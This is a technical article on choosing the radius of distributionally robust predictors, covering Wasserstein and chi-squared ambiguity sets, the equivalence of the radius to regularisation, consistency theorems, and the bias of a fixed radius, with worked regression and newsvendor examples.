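# Choosing the robustness radius of a distributionally robust predictor from finite samples

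## What is a distributionally robust predictor, and what does its radius control?

A distributionally robust predictor is a statistical or machine-learning model whose parameters minimise the worst expected loss over a set of probability distributions close to the training data. The loss measures how bad a prediction is, such as the squared error. The set contains every distribution within a chosen distance of the training samples, and this distance is called the radius. Ordinary training minimises only the average loss on the samples, which treats them as the true distribution.

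The idea comes from operations research. In 1958 Herbert Scarf asked how much stock a newsvendor should order when he knows only the mean and variance of demand. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the field from there and explain why researchers later used distances instead of means and variances to define sets of distributions. Very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, so a set defined by those two numbers stays wide however much data arrives. With a distance, the modeller can reduce the set's size to zero, but has to choose what size to use.

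### Why training loss is too optimistic

Let P be the true distribution, from which n training samples are drawn independently. The empirical distribution P̂ puts weight 1/n on each sample. Write R(Q, θ) for the expected loss of a model with parameters θ when the data follow a distribution Q. The ideal parameters minimise R(P, θ), but P is unknown. Empirical risk minimisation, the formal name for ordinary training, instead finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise R(P̂, θ), the average loss on the training samples.

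For parameters fixed in advance, training loss is right on average. For θ̂ it is too low on average, because the samples that selected θ̂ also grade it. Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen (2021), in *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators*, give the proof in one line, where every minimum runs over θ and E averages over possible training sets:

R(P, θ̂) ≥ min R(P, θ) = min E[R(P̂, θ)] ≥ E[min R(P̂, θ)] = E[R(P̂, θ̂)]

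The first inequality holds because no parameters do better than the best ones. The equality holds because training loss is unbiased for fixed θ. The last inequality holds because minimising separately on each training set gives an average loss at least as low as using one θ for all of them.

Suppose the task is to predict a quantity of variance 1 by a single constant, under squared error, from ten samples. The best achievable loss is 1. Empirical risk minimisation returns the sample mean, whose loss averages 0.9 on the training data and 1.1 on new data. With many parameters, the gap between training loss and loss on new data can be far larger. Statisticians call this overfitting, and decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse.

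### The worst case over a ball

Robust training replaces the training loss by a worst case:

minimise over θ:  max { R(Q, θ) : Q lies within ε of P̂ }

The set of admissible Q is the ambiguity set, and ε is its radius. The distributions that the maximisation ranges over also depend on how distance is measured, and most of the literature uses one of two families of distance.

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one into the other. Take four samples at 0, 1, 2 and 3, each with weight ¼. Moving the last one from 3 to 5 carries a quarter of the mass over a distance of 2, so the new distribution lies 0.5 away. The version most common in regression, of order 2, uses the root of the mean squared distance instead, which gives more weight to moving one sample a long way. Under order 2, the same move produces a distance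 of 1, while shifting all four samples by 0.5 produces a distance of 0.5 under either version.

Distributions in a divergence ball keep the samples where they are but can give them different weights. The chi-squared divergence, for instance, is the average squared relative change in weight. Suppose the four samples now have losses 0, 1, 2 and 3, and their weights change from ¼ each to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The relative changes are −60%, −20%, +20% and +60%, so the divergence is 0.2. The average loss rises from 1.5 to 2.0, and no other reweighting of that size raises it further. A general bound in the survey by Kuhn and colleagues confirms this. Over a chi-squared ball of size r, the worst-case loss is at most the average loss plus √r times the standard deviation of the losses. Here the bound is 1.5 + √0.2 × √1.25 = 2.0. The penalty is proportional to √r, so √r rather than r corresponds to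 ε.

The two balls protect against different things. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) point out in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* that a ball around the samples defined by relative entropy, another common divergence, never contains a continuous true distribution, whatever its radius. The distributions in this ball are reweightings of the samples, so they put all their probability on a finite set of points, and a continuous distribution gives any such set zero probability. A Wasserstein ball contains both continuous and discrete distributions, so a large enough one can contain the true distribution. Reweighting can still represent a different mix of the sampled cases, such as one with more hard cases.

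Searching over all distributions in a Wasserstein ball looks hopeless, since there are infinitely many. But the expected loss and the budget constraint are both linear in the plan that says where the mass goes, so the duality theory of linear programming applies. For the order-2 distance it gives

worst-case loss = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λε² + (1/n) Σᵢ max over Δ of [ ℓ(zᵢ + Δ, θ) − λ‖Δ‖² ] }

where ℓ is the loss and zᵢ the i-th sample. The number λ is a price on movement. At each sample separately, one looks for the displacement Δ that raises the loss most after paying that price; the outer minimisation then sets the price so that the movement just uses up the budget. A search over distributions has become n small searches and one number. With samples 0, 1, 2 and 3, a loss equal to the sample's own value and ε = 0.5, the price comes out at 1, every sample moves up by 0.5, and the worst-case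 loss is again 2.0.

### The radius as a regularisation weight

In linear regression the maximisation has a closed form, and the radius turns into something familiar. Suppose the model predicts an outcome y from features x by θ·x, with squared loss, and that the order-2 ball allows only the features to move. Moving the features of sample i by Δᵢ changes its residual by at most ‖θ‖ × ‖Δᵢ‖. The budget limits the root mean square of the movements to ε. By the triangle inequality, the root mean squared residual can then rise by at most ε‖θ‖, and it rises by exactly that much if each sample moves in proportion to its residual. Hence

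worst-case mean squared error = ( √[ (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − θ·xᵢ)² ] + ε‖θ‖ )²

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016) proved this equivalence in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, writing the budget as a squared distance δ = ε². Minimising the squared expression is the same as minimising its square root, which is the root mean squared error plus ε times the size of the coefficients. This is regularised regression, where large coefficients are penalised and the radius is the weight on the penalty. The 2021 tutorial omits the square root on the first term, which must be an error because at radius zero the formula would give the square of the mean squared error rather than the mean squared error itself.

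The distance used to measure movement determines which norm appears in the penalty. If the distance is the largest change in any single feature, the penalty is the sum of the absolute coefficients, and the robust predictor is the square-root Lasso, a standard method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. If the distance is Euclidean, the penalty is the Euclidean norm of the coefficients. If the outcome may move as well, the penalty is the norm of the coefficients together with an extra entry of 1, so it is positive even when all coefficients are zero.

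To see the radius at work, take one feature and one outcome, both scaled to mean zero and variance one in the sample, with a correlation of 0.6. The minimisation can then be solved by hand:

| Radius ε | Coefficient | Root mean squared error in training | Worst-case root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 0.6 or more | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

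The radius here is measured in standard deviations of the feature. Rescaling the feature requires rescaling the radius with it, and a value that suits one dataset is a poor guide to the right value for another.

Shrinking the coefficients can help by making them more stable. In their tutorial, Blanchet and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets, each with 100 samples and two features. When the correlation between the features was 0.95 or −0.95, the ordinary least-squares coefficients varied widely from one dataset to the next. The robust coefficients varied much less, but they were too close to zero. A larger radius increases both stability and bias, and which of the two matters more depends on the sample size and the unknown true distribution.

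Other losses behave similarly. For logistic regression and support vector machines, the worst-case loss over an order-1 ball on the features is exactly the average training loss plus ε times a norm of the coefficients. For smooth losses in general, the worst-case loss over an order-2 ball of small radius is approximately the average loss plus ε times the root mean squared gradient of the loss with respect to the data. So a Wasserstein ball penalises models whose loss changes sharply under small changes in the inputs, whereas a chi-squared ball penalises models whose losses are uneven across samples.

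### Radius zero and very large radii

At radius zero, the ball contains only the empirical distribution, so robust training is empirical risk minimisation. As the radius grows, the data gradually have less influence on the predictor. In the regression above, every radius from 0.6 upwards gives a coefficient of zero, so the predictor does not use the feature. Kuhn and colleagues report a well-known counterpart in portfolio choice. As the radius of a Wasserstein ball goes to infinity, the investor's best strategy is to split the money equally among all assets.

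The worst-case loss also degenerates at large radii. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) defines a critical radius for data in a bounded space. Each model in the class has an average transport cost for moving the data to the point where that model's loss is highest, and the critical radius is the smallest of these costs. Above it, at least one model's worst-case loss equals its largest possible loss anywhere in the space, and the bound is vacuous. A chi-squared ball reaches its limit at size n − 1, where all the weight can sit on the worst sample. In the example with four losses, this happens at size 3, and the worst-case loss is 3 for every larger ball.

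### Four aims for one number

Between these extremes, the right radius depends on its purpose. Researchers have used the radius for at least four purposes, and the earlier task of predicting with a constant from ten samples shows how much the right value differs among them. Assume the data are normal with variance 1 and the ball is of order 2, with the quantity being predicted allowed to move. The worst-case loss of a constant θ is then (√[(1/n) Σᵢ (zᵢ − θ)²] + ε)².

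**Lower out-of-sample loss.** The modeller wants the trained predictor to have low loss on new data from the true distribution. The radius that minimises this loss is called the oracle radius. Computing it requires knowing the true distribution, so modellers try to approximate it with cross-validation. In the example, the sample mean minimises the expression for every ε, so all radii give the same predictor and the same out-of-sample loss.

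**A valid certificate.** The minimised worst-case loss can also be used as an upper bound on the out-of-sample loss. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn call this bound a certificate and define its reliability as the probability, over training sets, that it holds. In the example, the radius matters a good deal for the certificate, even though it doesn't change the predictor. A radius of 0.1 raises a typical training loss of 0.9 to 1.1, the average loss on new data. But training sets vary, and a reliability of 95% requires a radius of roughly 0.5. A ball that contains the true distribution always gives a valid certificate, though a smaller ball may too.

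**A confidence region for the best parameters.** Each distribution in the ball has its own best parameters. In their 2016 paper, Blanchet and colleagues collect these parameters and look for the smallest radius at which the collection contains the best parameters for the true distribution with, say, 95% probability. In the example, the distributions within ε of the samples have means within ε of the sample mean. The collection is therefore the usual confidence interval for a mean, and the radius is 1.96/√10, or about 0.62. This criterion concerns where the best parameters lie, not which radius gives the lowest loss.

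**Protection against distribution shift.** A predictor may be used on data from a different distribution than its training data, and Le and Malick list such shifts among the motives for robust training. The radius must then reflect how far the distribution might shift. If the mean of the quantity may drift by one unit, the ball needs a radius of about 1 to include the drifted distribution. Ten million samples would determine the old distribution almost perfectly and shrink the radii of 0.5 and 0.62 almost to zero, but the ball would still need a radius of about 1 to cover the drift.

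## Why does a shrinking radius give a consistent predictor?

Suppose for now that the predictor will be used on data from the same distribution P as the training data. Robustness is then needed only because P is unknown. More samples reduce that uncertainty, so the ball can shrink as the sample size n grows. A robust predictor is consistent if, as n grows, its certificate converges to the lowest expected loss achievable under P and its parameters converge to ones that achieve it. For well-behaved losses, this happens whenever the radius tends to zero, at any rate.

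### A proof for Lipschitz losses

A loss is L-Lipschitz in the data if, for all parameter values, moving a data point by a distance t changes the loss by at most L × t. For example, the absolute error of a constant prediction has L = 1.

Let εₙ be the radius used with n samples, measured in the order-1 Wasserstein distance, and let dₙ be the distance between the empirical distribution P̂ and P. Let V(θ) be the worst-case loss over the ball, θₙ the parameters that minimise V, and C = V(θₙ) the certificate. Let J be the lowest expected loss under P and θ* the parameters that achieve it.

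Expected losses under two nearby distributions are close. The cheapest plan for turning P into another distribution Q moves the mass by the Wasserstein distance on average, so the expected loss changes by at most L times that distance. Now take any Q in the ball. It lies within εₙ of P̂, which lies dₙ from P, so by the triangle inequality Q lies within εₙ + dₙ of P. Hence V(θ) is at most R(P, θ) + L(εₙ + dₙ). In the other direction, the ball contains P̂ itself, so V(θ) is at least R(P̂, θ), which is at least R(P, θ) − L dₙ. Together,

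|V(θ) − R(P, θ)| ≤ L(εₙ + dₙ)  for every θ at once.

Two functions that never differ by more than some amount have minima that differ by no more than that amount, so the certificate C lies within L(εₙ + dₙ) of J. For the out-of-sample loss of the predictor itself,

R(P, θₙ) ≤ V(θₙ) + L dₙ ≤ V(θ*) + L dₙ ≤ J + L(εₙ + 2dₙ).

The middle step holds because θₙ minimises V. If P has a finite mean, dₙ tends to zero with probability one, at a rate that depends on the dimension of the data. So if εₙ also tends to zero, the certificate and the out-of-sample loss both converge to J.

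The parameters θₙ also converge to θ* if θ ranges over a closed and bounded set, R(P, θ) is continuous in θ, and θ* is the only minimiser. Under these conditions, the expected loss outside any small neighbourhood of θ* exceeds J by at least some fixed amount γ > 0. Once L(εₙ + 2dₙ) falls below γ, θₙ must lie inside that neighbourhood.

The bound on the certificate can be exact. Suppose a quantity equals 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, and we predict it by a constant under absolute error. The best constant is 0, with expected loss J = 0.3. If 35 of 100 samples equal 1, then dₙ = 0.05. For this loss, the worst case is the training loss plus the radius, so a radius of εₙ = 0.1 gives a certificate of 0.35 + 0.1 = 0.45. This exceeds J by 0.15, which is exactly εₙ + dₙ. With 3,050 ones in 10,000 samples and a radius of 0.01, the certificate is 0.315, and the excess falls to 0.015.

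The proof also covers order-2 balls. A root mean square is never smaller than a mean, so an order-2 ball lies inside the order-1 ball of the same radius.

In *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, Guo (2026) proves a more general inequality for Lipschitz losses. The certificates of two balls with different centres and radii differ by at most L times the sum of the distance between the centres and the difference between the radii. Comparing the ball of radius εₙ around P̂ with the ball of radius zero around P gives the bound above. Comparing balls of the same radius around P̂ and P shows that a predictor with a fixed radius also converges, but to the robust optimum. In Guo's framework, the centre need not be the empirical distribution, and a model may predict the radius from the data. The Lipschitz proof does not require εₙ to be fixed in advance, so a predictor whose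 radius is chosen from the data is still consistent as long as the radius tends to zero.

### The general theorem

In many models the Lipschitz constant grows with the size of the coefficients, and then no single L serves for all parameters. The consistency theorem of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn does without a common L. It has stronger conditions on the data and the radius instead:

- **Light tails.** For some exponent a > 1, the expected value of exp(‖z‖ᵃ) is finite, where z is a data point. A normal distribution passes with a = 1.5. An exponential distribution fails.
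- **A radius tied to confidence levels.** For each n the modeller picks a failure probability βₙ, and εₙ is the radius at which a concentration inequality guarantees that the ball contains P with probability at least 1 − βₙ. The βₙ must have a finite sum, and εₙ must tend to zero.
- **A loss that behaves in the data.** It grows at most in proportion to 1 + ‖z‖, with the same constant for all parameters, and wherever it jumps it takes the higher value (upper semicontinuity).
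- **A loss that behaves in the parameters.** The set of allowed parameters is closed, and wherever the loss jumps as θ varies, it takes the lower value (lower semicontinuity).

If the first three conditions hold, then with probability one the certificate converges to J and stays at or above it from some sample size onwards. If all four hold, any limit point of the parameters θₙ is optimal for P. The theorem does not guarantee that a limit point exists, since parameters in an unbounded set could diverge to infinity.

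The sum of the βₙ is an upper bound on the expected number of sample sizes at which the ball misses P. If the sum is finite, the Borel–Cantelli lemma implies that, with probability one, the misses eventually stop. With a constant βₙ of 0.05, the guarantee would allow a miss at one sample size in twenty indefinitely. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn suggest βₙ = exp(−√n), whose sum is about 1.7. A choice such as exp(−n) falls too fast. The radius depends on log(1/βₙ)/n, which would then stay constant, so the ball would never shrink. Between these extremes, according to the tutorial *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), the modeller can reduce the radius and the failure probability together as samples accumulate.

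Once the ball contains P and continues to do so as n grows, the worst case is at least the true expected loss, so J ≤ R(P, θₙ) ≤ C. The condition on the βₙ therefore ensures that the certificate eventually stays at or above the true optimum. For Lipschitz losses, the condition adds nothing else. *Consistency of Distributionally Robust Risk- and Chance-Constrained Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Cherukuri and Hota, 2020) applies the Lipschitz argument to decisions that must keep a measure of risk below a limit for every distribution in the ball, and remarks that a radius tending to zero suffices for convergence alone. In the 0–1 example, the share of ones in the sample has a standard deviation of about 0.46/√n. A radius of 1/n is much smaller than that when n is large, so the certificate lies below 0.3 in nearly half of all samples, although it still converges to 0.3.

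When the losses have no common Lipschitz constant, requiring the ball to contain P also prevents overfitting. For example, let x be uniform between 0 and 1, let y be +1 or −1 with equal probability regardless of x, and let the model predict y by sin(θx) under absolute error, where θ can be any real number. Every θ has an expected loss of exactly 1, because a prediction s misses by 1 − s or 1 + s with equal probability. But for any n, some very large θ makes the sine wave pass arbitrarily close to all n training points. If the radius shrinks too fast, the adversary cannot move the points far enough to disturb this fit, and the certificate stays near 0 as n grows. This cannot happen when the ball contains P, because the certificate is then at least the expected loss under P, which is 1.

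The other half of the proof shows that the certificate does not exceed J in the limit. It needs only one value of θ, chosen so that its expected loss under P is almost J. We approximate this loss from above by Lipschitz functions, apply the Lipschitz bound to each, and let n go to infinity before refining the approximation. The growth and upper semicontinuity conditions ensure that such an approximation exists.

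The light-tail condition serves a narrower purpose, which is to justify the formula for the radius. The Lipschitz proof managed with a finite mean.

### Three losses for which consistency fails

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also give three small examples, each of which violates one condition on the loss.

Suppose the data lie between 0 and 1, and P puts all its mass at 0. The loss jumps from 0 at the point 0 to 1 everywhere else, so J = 0. Every sample equals 0, so the empirical distribution equals P from the first sample on. But moving all the mass from 0 to ε gives a distribution only a distance ε away, and the loss there is 1. The certificate is therefore 1 for every positive radius and 0 only at radius zero.

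Losses that jump are common, such as the error rate of a classifier, which counts 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. But the failure depends on P having mass right at the jump. Suppose P is uniform between 0 and 1, and the loss is 1 above 0.5 and 0 below. With unlimited data, the adversary's best strategy is to move the mass just below 0.5 to just above it. Moving a fraction q of the mass uses q²/2 of the radius, so the worst-case loss is 0.5 + √(2ε). This converges to the true 0.5 as ε shrinks, but slowly, since a radius of 0.005 still adds 0.1. In a divergence ball, the jump does no harm even in the original example, because reweighting samples at 0 leaves them at 0.

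The worst-case loss can be infinite when the loss grows too fast. P again puts all its mass at 0, but the data may now lie anywhere on the line and the loss is z². The adversary moves a fraction ε/ρ of the mass to a distant point ρ. This shifts the distribution by ε in the order-1 distance and gives an expected loss of ερ. With a radius of 0.01, moving one ten-thousandth of the mass by 100 gives a loss of 1, and moving one millionth of it by 10,000 gives a loss of 100. Because ρ can be arbitrarily large, the worst-case loss is infinite at every positive radius.

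Squared error is the most widely used loss in regression, but the problem in this example depends on the order of the distance. Under order 2, moving a fraction q of the mass by ρ requires qρ² ≤ ε². The expected loss is also qρ², so the worst case is ε², which goes to zero with ε. Kuhn and colleagues prove the general version for order-p balls with p > 1. If the loss is smooth and grows no faster than the p-th power of the distance, the gap between its worst case and its average shrinks at least in proportion to the radius. The closed form for linear regression in the previous section behaves the same way. Bounding the data space also solves the problem. If all data must lie between −B and B, squaring is Lipschitz with constant 2B, and the worst case in the example falls to εB.

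If the loss jumps as the parameters change, a sequence of optimal predictors can converge to a bad one. Suppose the parameter θ lies between 0 and 1, and the loss is 0 for θ below ½ and 1 from ½ upwards, whatever the data. A training procedure could return ½ − 1/(2n) from n samples, which is 0.45 for ten samples and 0.495 for a hundred. Each of these values is optimal, with zero loss, but they converge to ½, where the loss is 1. This can happen whatever the radius, and also with empirical risk minimisation. It does little harm in practice, because the out-of-sample loss is 0 at every sample size and nobody uses the limit.

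So none of the conditions on the loss can be dropped in general, though the predictor may still be consistent in a particular problem that violates one. The most useful lesson for the modeller is to match the order of the distance to the growth of the loss.

### Covariance estimation

Little of this depends on the Wasserstein distance or the empirical distribution, as a result on covariance matrices shows. The covariance matrix of several quantities lists their variances and covariances. Its usual estimate, the sample covariance matrix, is unreliable when there are few samples relative to the number of quantities. On average, its largest eigenvalue is too high and its smallest too low. In *A Geometric Unification of Distributionally Robust Covariance Estimators*, Yue, Rychener and colleagues (2024) start from any estimate, called the nominal estimate, and draw a ball around it using one of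 seven divergences between matrices. They then minimise the worst-case squared error over the ball. The solution is the matrix in the ball with the smallest sum of squared entries, and it has the same eigenvectors as the nominal estimate but smaller eigenvalues.

Their Proposition 7 states that if the nominal estimate converges to the true covariance matrix with probability one and the radius tends to zero, the robust estimate also converges to the true matrix. For a single quantity, the Wasserstein divergence between two variances is the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the ball allows a divergence of up to 0.01, the standard deviation may differ from its nominal value by up to 0.1. The robust estimate is the smallest value allowed, so a nominal value of 2 gives a robust value of 1.9. As the nominal value approaches the true value and the allowed divergence approaches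 zero, the robust value also approaches the true value.

In general the proof takes more work, because some of these divergences violate the triangle inequality that the Lipschitz proof uses. Yue and colleagues work with the eigenvalues instead. Each robust eigenvalue lies between zero and its nominal counterpart, so the sequence is bounded and has convergent subsequences. Because the robust estimate lies in the ball, the divergence between each robust eigenvalue and its nominal counterpart is at most a bound set by the radius, which tends to zero. Since the divergence is zero only when the two are equal, every convergent subsequence has the same limit, the true eigenvalue. The proposition also requires that the divergence be smooth and that the ball exclude the zero matrix, which would otherwise always be the estimate.

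The proof does not assume that the ball contains the true matrix. The reweighting balls used for prediction also need not contain the true distribution P for the predictor to be consistent, and they never do when P is continuous. If the standard deviation of the losses stays bounded over all parameters and the size of a chi-squared ball tends to zero, then by the bound in the previous section, the gap between robust training and empirical risk minimisation also tends to zero. The robust predictor is then consistent whenever empirical risk minimisation is.

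### What consistency leaves undecided

Consistency is a weak requirement on the radius. In the one-feature regression from the previous section, the correlation and the best coefficient are both 0.6. For a radius ε below 0.6, the robust coefficient is 0.6 − 0.8ε/√(1 − ε²), and for larger radii it is zero. The table shows this coefficient for four rules whose radius is zero or tends to zero. The sample correlation is held at exactly 0.6 for every sample size to isolate the effect of the radius.

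| Samples | ε = 0 | ε = 1/√n | ε = n^(−1/10) | ε = 1000/√n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 million | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 100 million | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| 10 billion | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

All four rules are consistent, but with a million samples, one still sets the feature's coefficient to zero and another reduces it by a third. Even a theorem that specified the rate at which the radius must shrink would not distinguish 1/√n from 1000/√n, because both shrink at the same rate.

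The proof gives no reason to prefer a positive radius, because its bound on the out-of-sample loss, J + L(εₙ + 2dₙ), is lowest when εₙ is zero, which is ordinary training. It shows that any harm from robustness vanishes as the sample grows, but any benefit has to come at finite sample sizes. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* that too large a radius at these sizes makes the predictor too conservative to learn from the data, and too small a radius leaves it sensitive to noise.

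Consistency depends only on the limit, so it also doesn't constrain the radius at any single sample size. A modeller with 200 samples could set the radius to 5 at n = 200 and to 1/√n at every other sample size, and the predictor would still be consistent.

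## What does a predictor with a fixed radius converge to?

Now suppose the radius stays at the same positive value ε for every sample size. More data bring the centre of the ball, P̂, closer to the true distribution P, but the ball does not get smaller. In the limit it becomes the ball of radius ε around P, and the predictor converges to the parameters θ_ε that solve

minimise over θ:  max { R(Q, θ) : Q lies within ε of P }

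These parameters, θ_ε, are the robust optimum, and they usually differ from θ*, the parameters with the lowest expected loss under P. A fixed-radius predictor is a consistent estimate of θ_ε but a biased estimate of θ*. A modeller may prefer θ_ε, for instance because she expects the distribution to shift.

### Convergence and the central limit theorem

For an L-Lipschitz loss, this convergence follows from Guo's inequality in the previous section. If the data can take any value, there is also a short direct proof. Let Q be any distribution in the ball around P̂. An optimal transport plan from P to P̂ pairs each piece of P's mass with a sample. We construct Q′ by giving each piece the same displacement that its sample undergoes when P̂ turns into Q. The average size of the displacements is unchanged, so Q′ lies within ε of P. Each piece also stays the same distance from its sample, so Q′ lies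 within dₙ of Q, where dₙ is the distance between P̂ and P. The expected losses under Q and Q′ therefore differ by at most L dₙ.

The same construction works in the other direction, so the worst-case losses over the two balls differ by at most L dₙ for every θ, and the certificate converges to the worst-case loss of θ_ε. If θ_ε is the only minimiser and θ ranges over a closed and bounded set, the parameters converge to θ_ε.

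In their 2024 review, Blanchet and colleagues also give a central limit theorem, which John Duchi and Hongseok Namkoong proved for divergence balls. If θₙ is the predictor trained on n samples with a fixed radius, √n (θₙ − θ_ε) converges in distribution to a normal variable with mean zero. The proof relies on duality. For a divergence ball of size r, defined by a convex function φ with conjugate φ*, the worst-case loss is

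min over λ ≥ 0 and μ of { (1/n) Σᵢ λ φ*((ℓ(zᵢ, θ) − μ)/λ) + λr + μ }

Robust training minimises this expression over θ, λ and μ together. The expression is an average over the samples plus terms that do not depend on the data, so robust training has the same form as empirical risk minimisation with two extra parameters, and the classical theory of such minimisers applies. For Wasserstein balls, the review states only that the corresponding dual problem leads to a similar theorem.

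Suppose, for example, that an event has probability 0.3 and the predictor is a forecast of that probability, with squared error as its loss. In a chi-squared ball of size 0.04 around P, the probability of the event ranges from 0.21 to 0.39. Any forecast below one half has its highest expected loss when the event's probability is 0.39, so the robust optimum is also 0.39. With 10,000 samples, the fixed-radius forecast is within 0.01 of 0.39 in about 95% of training sets, and almost never near 0.3.

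The value 0.39 is also the ordinary best forecast for the distribution in the ball whose outcome is hardest to predict. Robust optima often have this property because the predictor and the worst distribution form an equilibrium, where each is the best response to the other.

Duchi and Namkoong also showed that, for divergence balls, no method can guarantee faster convergence when performance is measured by the worst-case loss over the ball around P. Blanchet and colleagues consider this criterion too conservative in practice. In 2024, they listed the Wasserstein case as an open problem.

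### A regression with one feature

Let Y = X + noise, where X and the noise are independent normal variables with mean zero and variance one. The true coefficient is 1. The model predicts Y by θX under squared error, and the order-2 ball allows only the feature to move. The residual is (1 − θ)X + noise, whose mean square is 1 + (1 − θ)². By the closed form for linear regression, the worst-case root mean squared error over the ball around P is

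√(1 + (1 − θ)²) + ε|θ|

Let u = 1 − θ be the amount by which the coefficient falls short of the truth. For coefficients between 0 and 1, the derivative is zero when u/√(1 + u²) = ε, which gives

u = ε/√(1 − ε²).

At ε = 0.1 the shortfall is 0.1005, so the coefficient converges to 0.8995. The shortfall reaches 1 at ε = 1/√2 (about 0.707), which is the correlation between X and Y. At this radius and above, the coefficient is zero.

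The table shows the results with unlimited data. All losses are mean squared errors. For comparison, the last column gives the worst-case loss from using the true coefficient of 1.

| Radius ε | Coefficient | Loss under P | Certificate | Worst-case loss of the true coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.01 | 1.20 | 1.21 |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.57 | 1.69 |
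| 0.5 | 0.42 | 1.33 | 1.87 | 2.25 |
| 0.707 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.91 |

At a radius of 0.1, the robust coefficient lowers the worst-case loss by about 0.01 and raises the loss under P by about the same amount. At a radius of 0.5, it lowers the worst-case loss by 0.38 and raises the loss under P by 0.33.

The fixed-radius predictor converges to the best coefficient for the worst distribution in the ball, where the feature contains an error correlated with the noise in Y. The adversary creates this error by moving each value of X in the opposite direction to its residual. At ε = 0.1, the feature becomes 0.99X − 0.0995 × noise, and ordinary least squares on data from that distribution would give a coefficient of 0.8995, the robust optimum.

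With finite samples, the robust coefficient also has a closed form. Let θ̂ be the ordinary least-squares coefficient, σ̂ the root mean squared residual and s the mean square of the feature in the sample. As long as the result is positive, the robust coefficient is

θ̂ − εσ̂/√(s(s − ε²)).

Its standard error is close to that of θ̂, because the second term is small and varies little. For ε = 0.1 the standard error is about 1.013/√n. The next table compares a fixed radius of 0.1 with a radius of 1/√n, using large-sample approximations. Bias is measured relative to the true coefficient.

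| Radius | Samples | Bias | Standard error | Size of bias relative to standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | −0.1005 | 0.101 | 1 |
| 1/√n | 100 | −0.1005 | 0.101 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | −0.1005 | 0.0101 | 10 |
| 1/√n | 10,000 | −0.0100 | 0.0100 | 1 |

The two rules give the same radius at 100 samples. At 10,000 samples, the standard error is ten times smaller under both rules, but the bias is smaller only with the shrinking radius. At a million samples, the bias with the fixed radius would be a hundred standard errors.

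The bias makes confidence intervals less reliable. Suppose an analyst reports the robust coefficient plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. When the bias equals one standard error, this interval contains the true coefficient in about 83% of training sets instead of 95%. With the fixed radius and 10,000 samples, it almost never contains the true coefficient, although it contains the robust optimum in 95% of training sets.

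The harm to prediction is smaller. With 10,000 samples, the fixed radius gives an average out-of-sample loss about 1% above the best achievable, compared with 0.02% for the shrinking radius and 0.01% for ordinary least squares, which is unbiased.

A fixed radius harms inference more than prediction, and the difference grows when features are correlated. One simulation in the 2021 tutorial by Blanchet and colleagues has two features with a correlation of 0.95, true coefficients of 1 and 0, and noise of variance one. With Euclidean distance and a radius fixed at 0.1, the same minimisation in two dimensions gives limits of 0.59 and 0.34. Splitting the weight between the features reduces the norm of the coefficients and, because the features are nearly interchangeable, raises the loss under P only from 1 to 1.02. But an analyst reading the coefficients would conclude that the second feature matters,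 and more data would make her more confident. Sampling noise could explain errors of this size at 100 samples, where the ordinary least-squares coefficients have standard errors of 0.32, but not at 10,000 samples, where the standard errors are 0.03.

The central limit theorem requires some regularity, which the one-feature regression lacks at one radius, ε = 1/√2, because the penalty ε|θ| has a kink at zero. At that radius, about half of all large training sets give a coefficient of zero and the rest give a positive one, so the limiting distribution is not normal. Above that radius, practically every large training set gives a coefficient of zero, so the feature no longer affects predictions and the standard error vanishes.

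### Bias in the certificate without bias in the predictor

A fixed radius biases the certificate at least as much as the predictor's loss, because the ball contains P in the limit. In the regression, the certificate converges to 1 + 2ε√(1 − ε²) and the predictor's loss to 1/(1 − ε²), while J, the lowest achievable loss, is 1. For small radii, the certificate therefore exceeds J by about 2ε, but the predictor's loss exceeds it by only about ε². The loss is flat around its minimum, so a small error in the coefficient raises it only slightly, whereas the adversary can raise the loss in proportion to the radius.

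In some problems, only the certificate is biased. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that if the loss is convex in the data and the data can take any value, the worst case over an order-1 ball is

average training loss + κ(θ) ε

where κ(θ) is the steepest slope of the loss as the data vary. If κ is the same for every θ, the second term is a constant, and the minimiser does not depend on the radius.

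Suppose, for example, that a newsvendor loses 1 on each unsold newspaper and 3 on each customer he has to turn away. His best order is the 75th percentile of demand. The steepest slope of his cost as a function of demand is 3 whatever he orders, because each customer beyond the stock adds 3 to the cost. With a radius of 10 newspapers, he orders the same number as with a radius of zero, but the certificate is 30 higher. As data accumulate, his order converges to the true 75th percentile, and the certificate converges to 30 above the true optimal cost. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn credit this observation to Vishal Gupta and suggest that it may explain why ordinary training performs surprisingly well in such problems.

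The order is independent of the radius only if demand has no upper limit. If demand could not exceed a known maximum D, a very large radius would allow every distribution between 0 and D. The newsvendor would then balance the cost of zero demand against the cost of demand D, and order 0.75 × D regardless of the data.

### Portfolios at large radii

Whether κ is constant can also depend on how the modeller measures distance. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn study an investor who divides her money among ten assets without short selling. She minimises the expected loss plus ten times the average of the worst 20% of losses. For this objective, κ is 51 times a norm of the portfolio weights, and the choice of distance determines which norm.

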